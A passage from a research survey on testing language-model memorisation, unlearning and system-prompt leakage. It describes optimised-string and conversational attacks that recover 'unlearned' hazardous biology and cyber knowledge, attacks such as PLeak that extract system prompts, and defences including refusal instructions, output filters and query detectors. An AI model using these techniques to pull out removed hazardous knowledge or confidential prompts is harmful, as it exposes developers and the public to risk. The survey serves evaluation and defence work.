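For ten tokens, the rate for unseen text is about 24% of the 7.54% rate for training text. That share is what predictable wording alone would produce, and a study without controls would have attributed it to memorisation. The comparison does not show which of the reproduced passages the model had stored. For 50 tokens, the control rate comes from a single passage, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

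Longer passages therefore give stronger evidence even though the model reproduces fewer of them. Cooper and colleagues confirmed this using the probability of each continuation instead of the yes-or-no result. To hold the false-positive rate at 0.1%, they needed a probability above 0.95 for ten-token continuations but only about 0.000009 for 50-token ones. After they subtracted the false-positive rate, 1.06% of the ten-token continuations and 2.64% of the 50-token ones showed memorisation.

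Good controls are hard to find. Text published after the training cutoff can quote older text, and checking found such material in 12 of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls. Removing those 12 raised the estimate of memorised 50-token continuations from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest level. Contaminated controls raise the threshold for counting text as memorised, which hides memorisation. Controls that are harder to predict than the tested text lower the threshold and lead to false claims, so news sentences are risky controls for quotations.

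Cooper and colleagues also use this point against researchers who reject extraction as evidence of memorisation because models sometimes complete text from outside their training data. They cite *How much do language models memorize?* as an example and object that it did not remove near-copies of training text from the passages it treated as unseen, so a model that completes a near-copy may well be remembering it.

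### What the ratio still measures

Cooper and colleagues designed their test to work with any extraction score, so a tester can keep MiniPrompt and replace the threshold of 1 with a comparison against fresh quotations. They did not run ACR on a full set of controls, and the share of unseen quotations that would pass remains unknown.

Very high ratios are persuasive evidence of memorisation even without controls, because the prompt is too short to encode the text. In one example by Schwarzschild and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat received a fixed request for a famous quotation followed by two optimised tokens, and produced a particular 16-word quotation. One of the tokens was the start of the quotation's first word. Two tokens carry about 30 bits, while 16 words at 4 bits or more each need at least 64, so much of the quotation must have come from the model. The estimate of bits per word has to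 come from a model that has not seen the text, and such a model is hard to find for a famous quotation. A tester could instead use the average for new quotations in the same style.

Schwarzschild and colleagues anticipated part of this. They suggest setting a separate threshold for each text, based on how much an ordinary compression program or a second language model that wasn't trained on the text can compress it. Far fewer texts counted as memorised when they used SMAZ, a program for compressing short strings. Such a threshold accounts for predictable wording but not for how well the optimiser can pass information through the prompt, which controls do measure.

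ACR can also reveal stored text that a completion test misses. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added a system prompt telling Llama 2 not to give famous quotations, the model refused and the earlier optimised prompt stopped working, but a new search found another short prompt that produced the same quotation. Over five quotations, the paper reports an average ratio of 6.54 with the instruction and 4.74 without it. It also describes the instruction as making compression harder, so the two figures are probably swapped. Either way, the quotations remained easy to elicit, as expected, since the instruction had not changed the weights. The ratios are somewhat inflated because the prompt length counts only the optimised tokens, not the fixed request.

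Cooper and colleagues ran an experiment on books that separates whether a model has memorised a text from whether an outsider could extract it. They compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with a Dan Brown novel published after the training cutoff. They slid a window along each book, giving the model 50 tokens at a time and computing the probability the model assigned to the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if its probability was higher than that of any passage in the newer novel, after removing quotations of older works.

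By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. For several books, the lowest thresholds that Cooper and colleagues derived this way were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, far below the 0.1% minimum in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the passage at least once. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a text extractably memorised only if it beats the controls and the model would almost certainly produce it in a realistic number of attempts.

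The ratio is easier to interpret when a tester compares the same text on two versions of a model. *Obliviate* (2025), which presents a way to stop a model from reproducing chosen text word for word, measures the ACR of the first five sentences of *Harry Potter* before and after the change and finds that it fell below 1. Differences in wording cannot explain the fall, because the sentences were the same both times. But the change may also have made the model harder to steer towards any exact string, an objection that applies to any test of unlearning that relies on optimised prompts. Running fresh sentences through both versions would show whether their ratios fell too. Five sentences is also a small sample.

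## Testing whether unlearned knowledge is gone

Developers sometimes have to remove something from a trained model. A person may invoke a legal right to have their data erased, a publisher may object to the use of a book, or the model may contain information that would help somebody build a weapon. Retraining without the material would remove it, but this costs too much for a large model. Unlearning instead changes the trained model so that it no longer contains or reveals the chosen knowledge. Ideally, the result would be indistinguishable from a model that was never trained on the material.

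Jailbreaks show that a model can refuse to reveal knowledge it still holds. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge from the weights, so that no jailbreak can extract it. An optimised string can test whether the knowledge is gone. If the string makes an unlearned model answer correctly, the model probably still held the knowledge, unless the string itself supplied the answers.

A model can state the same fact in many ways, so a tester cannot check for knowledge by looking for one exact text, as with a memorised passage. The tester instead asks questions with known answers and counts how many the model gets right. False successes are easier in this test, because picking the right one of four options takes only two bits of information, far fewer than reproducing a passage of text.

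### Two searches with opposite results

The best-known test began in March 2024, when Li, Pan and colleagues released an unlearning method and *The WMDP Benchmark*, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts had removed questions that were themselves sensitive. Each question has four options, and the model's answer is the letter it gives the highest probability, so guessing scores 25%.

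Their method fine-tunes the model to shift its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, away from their usual values on hazardous text while keeping them unchanged on ordinary text. Later work mostly uses a variant called RMU, which pushes the activations in a random direction. On Yi-34B, an open chat model with 34 billion parameters, the original method cut the biology score from 76.3% to 30.9%, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%.

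Li and colleagues tested whether GCG could recover unlearned knowledge with one biology question and one cybersecurity question, both reworded slightly so that the original model refused to answer. GCG extracted the answers from the original model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one GPU.

The test covered only two questions on one model, and Li and colleagues call it qualitative. The attack also faced a different obstacle before and after unlearning. The original model could answer the questions but refused to, so an ordinary jailbreak was enough. Unlearning then scrambled the activations through which GCG computes its gradient, so the search may have had little to guide it.

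Six months later, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) presented a search designed for unlearned models in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They attacked three altered versions of Zephyr-7B, another open chat model. The first was the published RMU version. They made the second with NPO (negative preference optimisation), which trains a model to give unwanted answers a lower probability than a reference copy does. For comparison, they made the third with DPO (direct preference optimisation), a common form of safety training, so that it would refuse questions on the same subjects.

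Their search, enhanced GCG, places the string before the question. It has no fixed text to target, so its loss falls as the altered model's activations and the start of its answer become more like the original model's. They optimised the string on only six questions, all of which the original model had answered correctly and the altered model wrongly. They then tested the finished string on all 1,273 biology questions.

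| Version of Zephyr-7B | Plain questions | With the optimised string | Share of the lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | – | – |
| RMU | 29.9% | 53.9% | 70% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 47% |
| DPO (trained to refuse) | 27.9% | 49.0% | 58% |

The attack recovered more of the accuracy lost through RMU than of the accuracy lost through ordinary refusal training. NPO resisted the attack best, but it also did more damage to the model, lowering its MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%. In cybersecurity, where the original model scored only 42.6%, the attack string raised the RMU model's score from 27.7% to 35.3%.

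Łucki and colleagues attribute the earlier failure partly to the search method. Standard GCG works poorly when the activations are noisy, so an unlearning method that adds noise can appear to have erased knowledge when it has only made the attack fail. Their own strings were also sensitive to the input format. One scored 51.4% with the chat template and 31.2% without it, so a tester who tries only one format can miss a working string.

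The search, as tested, requires the original model, which an attacker could simply question instead. It is therefore more useful as a test for developers than as a simulation of a real attack.

### Whether the string carried the answers

Łucki and colleagues reasoned that an attack that doesn't change a model's weights can reach only knowledge that unlearning left in them. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) disputed this inference in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. The attack string itself may supply the answers, just as a short prompt may supply a memorised text.

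Their argument starts from a count of bits. The strings Łucki and colleagues used had 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so each could hold about 1,500 bits. The benchmark has just under 1,300 biology questions, each answer takes two bits, and the attacked model got about 55% right, which comes to about 1,430 bits. By this estimate, a string had just enough room to hold the answers the model got right.

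The estimate of what the answers take is too high. A guesser already gets a quarter of the questions right for nothing, and a string that only has to reach 55% may make mistakes wherever that saves space. Rate–distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with imperfect copies, gives the minimum number of bits per question for an accuracy a on four equally likely options:

bits = 2 + a · log₂ a + (1 − a) · log₂((1 − a)/3)

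The formula gives 0 bits at 25% accuracy and 2 bits at 100%, as it should. At 55% it gives about 0.29 bits per question, or about 380 bits for the set. Feng and colleagues could have made a stronger claim, because the string could hold nearly four times as many bits as needed, and 26 freely chosen tokens would have been enough.

But the string's capacity is only an upper limit on the information it held. Łucki and colleagues optimised the string on six questions, whose answers together amount to 12 bits, and the loss did not reward correct answers to the other 1,267. If the string improved those answers, it must have worked through something the questions have in common.

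A string that raises an unlearned model's score across a biology benchmark may be undoing the effect of unlearning in general and releasing the hidden knowledge. It may also be exploiting a pattern in the benchmark. If the right option tended to be the longest, for example, a string that made the model favour long options would raise the score without any knowledge of biology. There is some evidence that such patterns matter. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors in TOFU, a benchmark built around 200 of them, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on some of the questions. The model came out before anyone invented these authors, yet its accuracy also rose on questions about authors it had not been shown.

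Information could also leak from the original model, which can produce many of the answers and whose activations the loss uses. The search used that model only on the six questions, which limits the leak, but the count of bits does not rule it out.

### What the control settles

Feng and colleagues also tested the objection. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on the biology test questions until it overfitted, learning the answers by rote. They then optimised a string on this copy, using seven of the questions. When they put the string before the questions in the same benchmark, the original, unmodified model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

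With almost 1,300 questions, chance accounts for only one or two points, so the 14-point rise is real, although it comes from one string on one small model. It shows that an optimised string can raise the score of a model that has not undergone unlearning. A tester therefore cannot attribute the whole rise in an unlearned model's score to knowledge that unlearning failed to remove.

The source of the 14 points is still unclear. Feng and colleagues conclude that the string injected knowledge of the test questions into the model, which is possible because the overfitted copy held every answer. But a model that scores 39.9% already has some knowledge, and the string may have helped it use that knowledge or made it follow patterns the copy had learned in training.

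An optimised string that raises an unlearned model's benchmark score may carry answers itself, release knowledge the model still has, or exploit a pattern in the benchmark. To separate these explanations, the tester could overfit a copy of the model on half of the benchmark, optimise a string on that copy, and then test the original model with the string on both halves. If only the half used for overfitting improved, the string would have carried answers. If both improved equally, it would have released knowledge or exploited a pattern. A string optimised on a copy trained with deliberately wrong answers could help to tell those two apart.

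The control also differs from the experiment by Łucki and colleagues, who optimised their strings with an ordinary model that had not been trained on the test. Their string raised the RMU model's score by 24 points, against 14 in the control, but the difference between these gains is not meaningful because the models differ in size, training and starting score. The missing comparison would apply their string, or one made in the same way, to a model like Zephyr that never learned the hazardous material.

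Some evidence about RMU does not depend on a string. Łucki and colleagues estimated the average change that unlearning had made to the activations and cancelled it while the model ran. The RMU version then scored 64.7%, as high as the original model. When they made the estimate without the original model, the RMU version still scored 52.5% or 54.6%, depending on the comparison text. An average over many questions is unlikely to contain hundreds of separate answers, so the objection to strings does not undermine the claim that RMU mostly hid this model's knowledge.

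The results for NPO are less clear. The string, the cancelled change and fine-tuning on five examples of the unlearned material each brought its score to between 45% and 47%, well short of 64.4%. Łucki and colleagues take this as a sign that NPO removes knowledge more deeply. That is plausible because three quite different methods stopped at about the same level, though all three could have missed the same remaining knowledge.

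### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

The benchmark is multiple choice, but somebody who wants to use the knowledge needs the model to write it out. Feng and colleagues found that with the optimised string, the model scored 53.9% when they took its most probable letter as the answer. When they checked the text of its answer instead, it scored 26.3%, little better than without the string.

Picking the right answer from four options is easier than writing it, and partial knowledge can be enough to rule out two of them. Łucki and colleagues had seen the same gap between picking and writing answers. RMU makes a model write gibberish on the subjects it has unlearned. The strings they used restored normal conversation, but the model's answers were often wrong and overconfident. The 26.3% is best compared with the original model's score in the same format, since that model would also do worse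 at writing answers than at picking them.

Whether a model's score on multiple-choice questions or on written explanations matters more depends on the harm. A model that picks the right answer but cannot explain it is little help to someone trying to learn a dangerous procedure. But if the secret is a patient's diagnosis and an attacker can list four possible ones, the model fully reveals the secret by picking the right one.

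The format can also reverse the ranking of two unlearning methods. Feng and colleagues used the adversarial compression ratio on Zephyr-7B before unlearning and after RMU or NPO. For each of 100 questions per subject, they searched for a short string that would make the model give the correct answer, and counted a success if the string was shorter than a limit set for the task.

| What the model had to do | Result after unlearning, compared with the original model |
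|---|---|
| Rank the correct letter above the other three | Slightly fewer successes for both methods |
| Rank the correct letter above every other token | Far fewer successes for both methods |
| Write out the correct answer | Fewer successes for RMU in biology and cybersecurity, generally more for NPO |

It is odd that the model produced more correct answers after unlearning than before. NPO may have made it easier to steer towards any chosen text, regardless of what knowledge it retains. The search also optimised a separate string for each question, with the correct answer as its target, so the string itself could supply the answer much more easily than a single string used for the whole benchmark. Even one token can carry far more than the two bits needed to pick one of four letters. Success on the first task is therefore almost no evidence that the model retains the knowledge.

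Feng and colleagues recommend that testers state how much information their attack could have supplied, and report results in several formats side by side. They also suggest using memorisation tests such as the compression ratio as a strict standard, under which unlearning has failed if a text still counts as memorised afterwards. This standard depends on the test being reliable, and a positive result on the compression ratio is not proof without matched controls.

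### The same model, attacked twice

In 2026, researchers began to build optimised strings into benchmarks. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) extended the WMDP questions with three attacks. One of them, enhanced GCG, produces optimised strings. The other two, DIA and Crescendo, lead up to the question over several turns of conversation and need no access to the model's weights.

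They also added 100 harmless expert questions per subject, close to the unlearned material, to see how much neighbouring knowledge a method destroys. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote these questions, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity set. The original models got almost all of them right, so they are easier than the WMDP questions. The table gives biology scores for RMU, NPO and three other methods: SimNPO, which is NPO without the reference copy; ELM, which trains a model to write like a novice in the subject; and OrthoGrad, which adjusts each unlearning step so that it interferes less with knowledge the model should keep.

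| Model and method | Plain questions | Optimised string | Better of the two conversations | Nearby harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1% | – | – | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 25.7% | 26% |
| Llama-3-8B, ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 25.9% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 25.3% | 36% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 24.7% | 29% |
| Llama-3-8B, OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 24.7% | 38% |
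| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9% | – | – | 98% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 30.9% | 47% |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 26.6% | 49.3% | 54.1% | 28% |

The five unlearning methods score about the same on plain questions to Llama 3. Under the optimised string their scores range from 28.1% to 62.5%, so the plain-question score is of little use for telling which methods remove knowledge and which hide it. Conversational attacks recovered almost nothing from Llama 3, but one of them, Crescendo, worked better than the string on the ELM version of Zephyr.

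RMU on Llama 3 looks like the only success, but the model also does no better than guessing on the harmless biology questions, and its MMLU score fell from 60.1% to 40.2%. Its failure on the dangerous biology questions therefore doesn't show that RMU removed only the dangerous knowledge.

Diamant and colleagues attacked the RMU version of Zephyr using the same published weights as Łucki and colleagues and the attack code that Łucki and colleagues had released. Their string reached 36.4%, while the earlier one had reached 53.9%. Since the weights were the same, the gap of more than 17 points must come from how the two teams ran the search and asked the questions. A benchmark that runs the search once per model therefore partly measures chance variation in the search.

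Diamant and colleagues do not report scores for the original models under attack, so the table cannot show how much an attack string raises the score of a model that has not undergone unlearning. The control by Feng and colleagues requires this comparison.

### Prompts that contain the answer

Diamant and colleagues encountered readable prompts that supplied the answer. They had planned to use another attack, PAIR, in which one language model writes prompts for another and improves them after each reply. Some of the prompts stated the answer outright, which a filter could catch. Others gave background that pointed towards the right option, and the researchers found no reliable way to exclude these, so they dropped the attack. People cannot check an optimised string of apparent gibberish for supplied answers by reading it.

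*REBEL*, a black-box method from Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026), is vulnerable to the same problem. An attacking model writes many prompts for each question, a second model or a probability scores the replies, and the attacking model rewrites the best prompts, for up to 4,220 prompts in all. On 100 biology questions from WMDP, the success rate on unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 21% to 32% with plain questions and 31% to 93% with *REBEL*, depending on the unlearning method.

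The attacking model is given the correct answer and, for multiple-choice questions, the probability of every option. It searches for a prompt using the question being scored, whereas the string of Łucki and colleagues had to work on questions not used in the search. With thousands of attempts, an easily steered model could end up choosing the right letter without knowing anything. Two of the six methods stayed at 31% and 33% under the same attack, so the prompts cannot force the right letter on every model. A high score may still mean either that knowledge remained or that the model is easily steered. Repeating the search with a wrong option as the goal would help to decide, because a model that can be steered to wrong options equally often is not showing knowledge.

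Correct answers are harder to guess when the questions are open-ended and about invented people, as in TOFU. REBEL recovered between 8.25% and 60% of the forgotten facts from models unlearned on TOFU, while plain questions recovered at most 4.75%. Rybak and colleagues also recovered 45.25% from the model that leaked most, which was unlearned with SimNPO, by drawing 1,000 answers without adapting the prompts. The attacker again knew the answers, though, and a prompt can hint at a fact, as it can at a multiple-choice letter.

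Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, applied prompts of this kind to four unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They asked 40 questions about two of the invented authors, each in eight styles of attack. The success rates were between 72.8% and 84.3%, close to the 87.5% for the model before unlearning. Several of these versions had scored above 0.91 out of 1 on Forget Quality, which measures how closely a model resembles one never trained on text about the two authors.

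The high leak rates depend on a low threshold. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 1, and Gupta and colleagues counted anything above 0.2 as a leak. The judge that Rybak and colleagues used classed replies scoring around 0.8 as not leaked. Gupta and colleagues checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven, but ten replies are too few to estimate how often the judge errs. The 87.5% is also only an upper bound. The corresponding lower bound would come from running the same attacks on a model that was never trained on data about the two authors, and the Forget Quality measure uses such a model as its reference. Simply asking the questions in seven other languages gave a leak rate of 2.95%.

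### When no ignorant model exists

TOFU's data describes invented authors, so a developer can train one model with that data and one without it, and use the second as the baseline for unlearning. Such a pair usually doesn't exist for real knowledge because retraining costs too much. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses invented subjects as examples of what a model does not know.

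An alternative to attacking a model is to examine its activations. This test asks the model a question about a subject, repeats it with the names replaced by neutral ones, and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Across many questions, the differences should point in a similar direction if the model knows the subject and scatter if it does not. This measure separated Harry Potter from the invented TOFU authors in all ten models tested. It uses no optimised string that could itself supply the answer. However, the separation may partly reflect how familiar the names are, rather than whether the model knows facts about them.

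After unlearning, the measure sometimes disagreed with the model's answers. One method reduced Llama-3-8B's overlap with the forgotten text to zero but left the pattern in the activations nearly unchanged, which suggests that the knowledge was still there. The measure cannot replace an attack, though, because across 44 or 45 unlearned models its correlation with what attacks recovered was only about 0.5 in absolute value, and the sign depended on the attack. More scatter was associated with less recovery for the attack that put examples in the prompt, but with more recovery for GCG.

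A failed GCG search can be misleading. Peleg and colleagues used five methods to unlearn three subjects, including Harry Potter, from three models. GCG recovered nothing from Llama-3-8B under any of the methods, but five quite different methods are unlikely to have all erased the knowledge completely. In tests by Diamant and colleagues, enhanced GCG raised the accuracy of unlearned versions of the same model to as much as 62.5%, though on different, multiple-choice questions.

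### Refusals that reveal what was removed

All these tests assume that the tester knows what the model was meant to forget. An outsider who doesn't know can find clues in unusual refusals, because several unlearning methods train a model to refuse questions about the removed material. If a hospital's assistant answers ordinary questions about a patient but refuses one about a particular treatment, the refusal suggests that the patient received it.

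Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, turned this into a search that uses only ordinary messages and replies. The attacker splits questions about material the model has kept into names and sentence patterns, then recombines them, favouring those that have drawn suspicious refusals. The search was tested on three benchmarks of mostly invented facts, with three models and three unlearning methods. When a model had forgotten one person or pair of companies, the search always identified the right one. It then reconstructed an average of 86% to 95% of the forgotten questions, depending on the benchmark.

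Hiding the forgotten answers better did not stop the attack. On one benchmark, the unlearning method NPO had reduced the overlap with the forgotten answers to zero, but Au and colleagues still reconstructed 96% of the forgotten questions. A reconstruction only had to match the topic of the forgotten question, not its wording, and between a third and two-fifths of the questions that the attack produced had never been unlearned. The attack also relies on names that appear in both the kept and the removed material.

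## Protecting confidential text and testing the protection

Text in a model's context is easier to protect than information in its weights, because the developer decides what enters the context. Developers can leave a secret out or restrict who can access it. Stopping a model from repeating a secret already in its context is much less reliable.

### Keeping secrets out of the context

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. Passwords and API keys (codes that let a program use an outside service) belong in the software around the model. That software can call the service without giving the model the key.

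OWASP argues that the leaked wording of a prompt is rarely the real problem. Suppose a bank's chatbot prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. An attacker who reads the prompt gains little if the bank's payment system enforces the limit. If only the prompt enforces it, an attacker may get round the limit without seeing the wording. OWASP adds that people can work out many of a chatbot's rules just by using it.

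Some developers put keys in prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (June 2026) studied 1,200 applications on six platforms and found that 1.6% of the leaking applications, about 17, exposed access secrets. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had put the key for a mapping service in the prompt. Another 4.7% exposed documents from a private knowledge base, and 2.9% exposed the developer's personal details, in some cases a home address.

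Moving a key out of the prompt takes little work, but it does not help a company that wants to hide the instructions themselves. Every leaking prompt in the study revealed the application's task and rules.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of risks in August. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, this edition renamed system prompt leakage "hidden context exposure", which covers any context not meant for the user. SecureFlag, a security training company, includes retrieved documents and tool descriptions in this category and advises developers to assume that attackers can discover them.

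### Limiting what retrieval and tools can reach

Some confidential text, such as a customer's own records, has to enter the context. The software can check who is asking before it fetches anything, and search only the documents that this user may read. A string that makes the model copy its whole context then reveals nothing new to the user.

OWASP recommends doing these checks in ordinary software, which applies the same rule every time and leaves a record that auditors can inspect. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP advises using several agents, each with only the access its task requires.

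Restricting retrieval doesn't depend on the model resisting an attack, so a better optimiser does not weaken this protection. In the LeakDojo tests, total leakage was close to the share of passages retrieved multiplied by how often the model leaked. Restricting retrieval therefore lowers the total even if the model copies everything it reads. The drawbacks are engineering work and lost features. For example, an assistant cannot summarise a colleague's files if it cannot open them.

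Permission checks do not stop injected instructions from making a model send out data that the user is entitled to see. To prevent this, the developer also has to restrict where tools can send data. Mistral did this when it stopped LeChat from loading images from external addresses.

### Telling the model not to reveal its prompt

The protection with the least overhead is a sentence in the system prompt that forbids disclosure. It adds a few tokens to each request and seldom harms ordinary answers, but it is weak against strings optimised to extract the text.

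Hui and colleagues added an instruction to the social-reasoning prompts telling the model to ignore requests for the prompt, then attacked the prompts again. PLeak's substring match was 90.6%, against 24.4% for the handwritten queries of Zhang and colleagues. Without the defence, PLeak scored 87.1% on these prompts with Llama 2, so the instruction seems to have made little difference. Hui and colleagues explain that PLeak's strings make the model copy whatever precedes them, so it copies the instruction along with the rest of the prompt.

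Putting the system prompt in quotation marks, with some extra formatting, worked better. PLeak fell to 48.5% and the handwritten queries to 2.9%. But Hui and colleagues had optimised their strings on unquoted prompts, so the protection might be weaker against an attacker who expected the quotation marks.

Zheng and colleagues tested defensive instructions on four newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the average similarity between the extracted text and the true prompt by only 6.0%. On Claude Opus 4.5 the similarity rose slightly, from 0.600 to 0.616. An instruction that described all the agent's attack tactics and how to respond to them lowered the average by 18.4%, from 0.719 to 0.587.

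Reconstructions with no key terms can also reach such scores, so the fall could mean that a partial leak became smaller or that nothing had leaked in either case.

Li and colleagues found that an instruction weakened every attack they tried, including their own, and reduced the share of key terms recovered more than it reduced semantic similarity. They had not designed any of the attacks to get past a defence, so their result shows that an instruction helps against an unprepared attacker. The PLeak result shows that an instruction does little against a string that triggers copying.

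About 52% of the leaking applications in the June 2026 study had instructions not to disclose the prompt. To tell whether such instructions help, the researchers would also need to know what share of the applications that did not leak had them.

### Attention drift

The same researchers investigated why these instructions fail by looking at attention, the step that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. The model scores every earlier token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Softmax is exponential, so a token that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times the weight.

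The experiment combined 10 system prompts, 100 defensive instructions and 200 leaking queries, which gave 200,000 runs on each of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each run, the researchers calculated

defence attention ratio = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

where A_def is the average weight on the tokens of the defensive instruction and A_adv the average weight on the tokens of the attacker's query. At 0.5, the two kinds of token receive equal attention. The ratio tended to be lower when the prompt leaked than when the model refused, and the difference was already present at the first token of the reply. The researchers call this shift from the instruction to the query attention drift.

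They traced the difference to the scores. The query's tokens tend to match what the model is about to write more closely than the instruction's tokens, so slightly more of them receive positive scores, and those scores are slightly higher. Softmax then enlarges the gap. On Llama 2, the average positive score was 0.335 for the query and 0.242 for the instruction. These averages and the small difference in the number of positive scores would give the query's tokens only about 1.2 times the weight. If the gap is as large as the researchers describe, it must come mainly from a few tokens with much higher scores.

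The measurements show that low attention to the instruction is correlated with leaking, but not that one causes the other. Whether the model will copy the text may already be determined by the time it produces the first token, and the attention weights would then reflect that outcome.

### Filtering replies

Before the user sees a reply, an output filter compares it with the secret. Hui and colleagues tested a filter that deletes every sentence identical to one in the system prompt. They chose whole sentences because deleting single words would damage harmless replies that share words with the prompt.

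The filter cut PLeak's exact match on the 50 Poe applications from 68% to 30%, and that of all rival attacks to zero. Attackers can therefore evade exact-match filters, and a paraphrase of the prompt also passes. The filter needs a copy of the secret and has to hold back each sentence until it is complete. It can also delete legitimate answers. If a patient asks the dentist's chatbot about complaints, the right answer may be a sentence in its prompt.

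PromptKeeper checks for leaks using the likelihood of a reply rather than matching words. If the likelihood suggests a leak, it generates a new reply from a dummy system prompt. The June 2026 study tested it on LeakBench, a benchmark of 50 realistic system prompts with both queries meant to cause leaks and ordinary ones. PromptKeeper reduced leakage on two of three models but made the applications noticeably less useful. Its test relies on harmless replies having similar likelihoods, but the likelihoods of replies to open-ended questions vary widely, so it flagged many of these replies by mistake.

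### Detecting suspicious queries

A detector examines the user's messages before the model reads them. Detectors built for other attacks transfer poorly. DataSentinel, which looks for injected instructions, caught only 38.3% of LeakBench's leaking queries.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (October 2026) presents AdvGuard, which checks both single queries and whole sessions. A small language model first scores each query from 0 to 1 and blocks those that score above 0.8. AdvGuard then links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough. Someone who keeps rewording the same request builds up a large cluster of linked queries. Once a cluster contains 30 queries, a statistical test checks whether it is unusually large and tightly linked, and a neural network classifies whether its pattern looks like an attack.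 If it does, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

The researchers mixed one attack with every nine ordinary queries. AdvGuard caught 91.1% to 100% of the attacks and falsely flagged 0% to 3.4% of the harmless queries. In ordinary conversations with several turns, the false-alarm rate was 1.3% to 3.4%. AdvGuard added an average of 33 milliseconds per query.

AdvGuard's false-alarm rate of 3.4% is high for a service that sees few attacks. If 1,000 of every million queries are attacks, AdvGuard would raise about 34,000 false alarms on the other 999,000, so at least 97% of its alarms would be wrong. A false alarm about a cluster also locks the user out of the session.

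The researchers also put AdvGuard and other protections in front of four small open models. The table gives the range of substring match across the models.

| Protection | PLeak | LeakAgent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74–97% | 85–98% |
| Protective instructions before and after the user's message | 48–91% | 37–95% |
| Filter that removes leaked text | 9–29% | 9–33% |
| PromptKeeper | 0–1% | 0–3% |
| AdvGuard | 1–2% | 1–9% |

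PromptKeeper does much better on this test, which counts only complete copies, than on LeakBench, which also penalises partial and paraphrased leaks. The two tests use different models and queries as well.

The PLeak result probably overstates how well AdvGuard works. For the detection test, the researchers sent the target every candidate string that the search produced. A real attacker runs that search on a shadow model and sends the target only the finished strings. Hui and colleagues used four on Poe. AdvGuard needs 30 queries to examine a cluster, so only its check on single queries can stop an attack that uses four. That check caught at least 95% of the attacks in one set of tests but only 69% in another.

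AdvGuard also does not cover attackers who use several accounts, or instructions hidden in retrieved documents and tool output. All the test queries were in English.

### Training for resistance

A developer with access to the weights can fine-tune the model to refuse queries that try to extract confidential text. OWASP warns that this does not guarantee protection, and there is little evidence on how well it works. Li and colleagues left it out of their tests because of its cost. If a platform runs many products on one model, fine-tuning it for one product may also make the others worse.

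The June 2026 researchers therefore trained only a soft prompt, placed after the defensive instruction, and left the weights unchanged. Their method, AREA, uses gradient descent to minimise three losses together:

- an attention loss, which falls as the first token of the reply attends more to the defensive instruction and less to the user's message
- a refusal loss, which falls as the model becomes more likely to answer leaking queries with a fixed refusal sentence
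- a usefulness loss, which falls as the answers to ordinary questions become more like those of the unprotected application

Training takes about nine minutes per system prompt on one GPU. On LeakBench, where a language model rated leakage from 1 to 10, AREA lowered the average for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.40, compared with 6.14 for an instruction alone. The result does not confirm that attention drift causes leaks, because the refusal loss trains the model to refuse directly.

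AREA was less effective against a stronger attack, in which a language model rewrote the attack queries over 90 rounds and the researchers kept those whose replies came closest to the true prompt. The semantic similarity between the replies and the prompt rose to about 0.67, mostly through paraphrase. A real attacker could not select queries this way without already knowing the prompt, and less leaked when the attack used only the replies as feedback. AREA needs a new soft prompt for each system prompt and access to the model's embeddings, which customers of a closed service do not have.

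### Replacing the prompt with an unreadable one

Prompt obfuscation aims to make the text of a prompt useless if it leaks. In *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024) start from random tokens and search for a replacement prompt that makes the model answer sample questions as it would with the original. The loss measures the difference between the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts. The developer then deletes the original from the context.

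Pape and colleagues first used GCG to find ten ordinary tokens to replace each prompt. The replacements preserved the behaviour fairly well but still contained revealing words, such as "pirate" for a prompt that asked for a pirate accent. When they penalised readable text, the answers became less like the originals. A short replacement still has to convey the instruction, and ordinary tokens often do this by including a related word.

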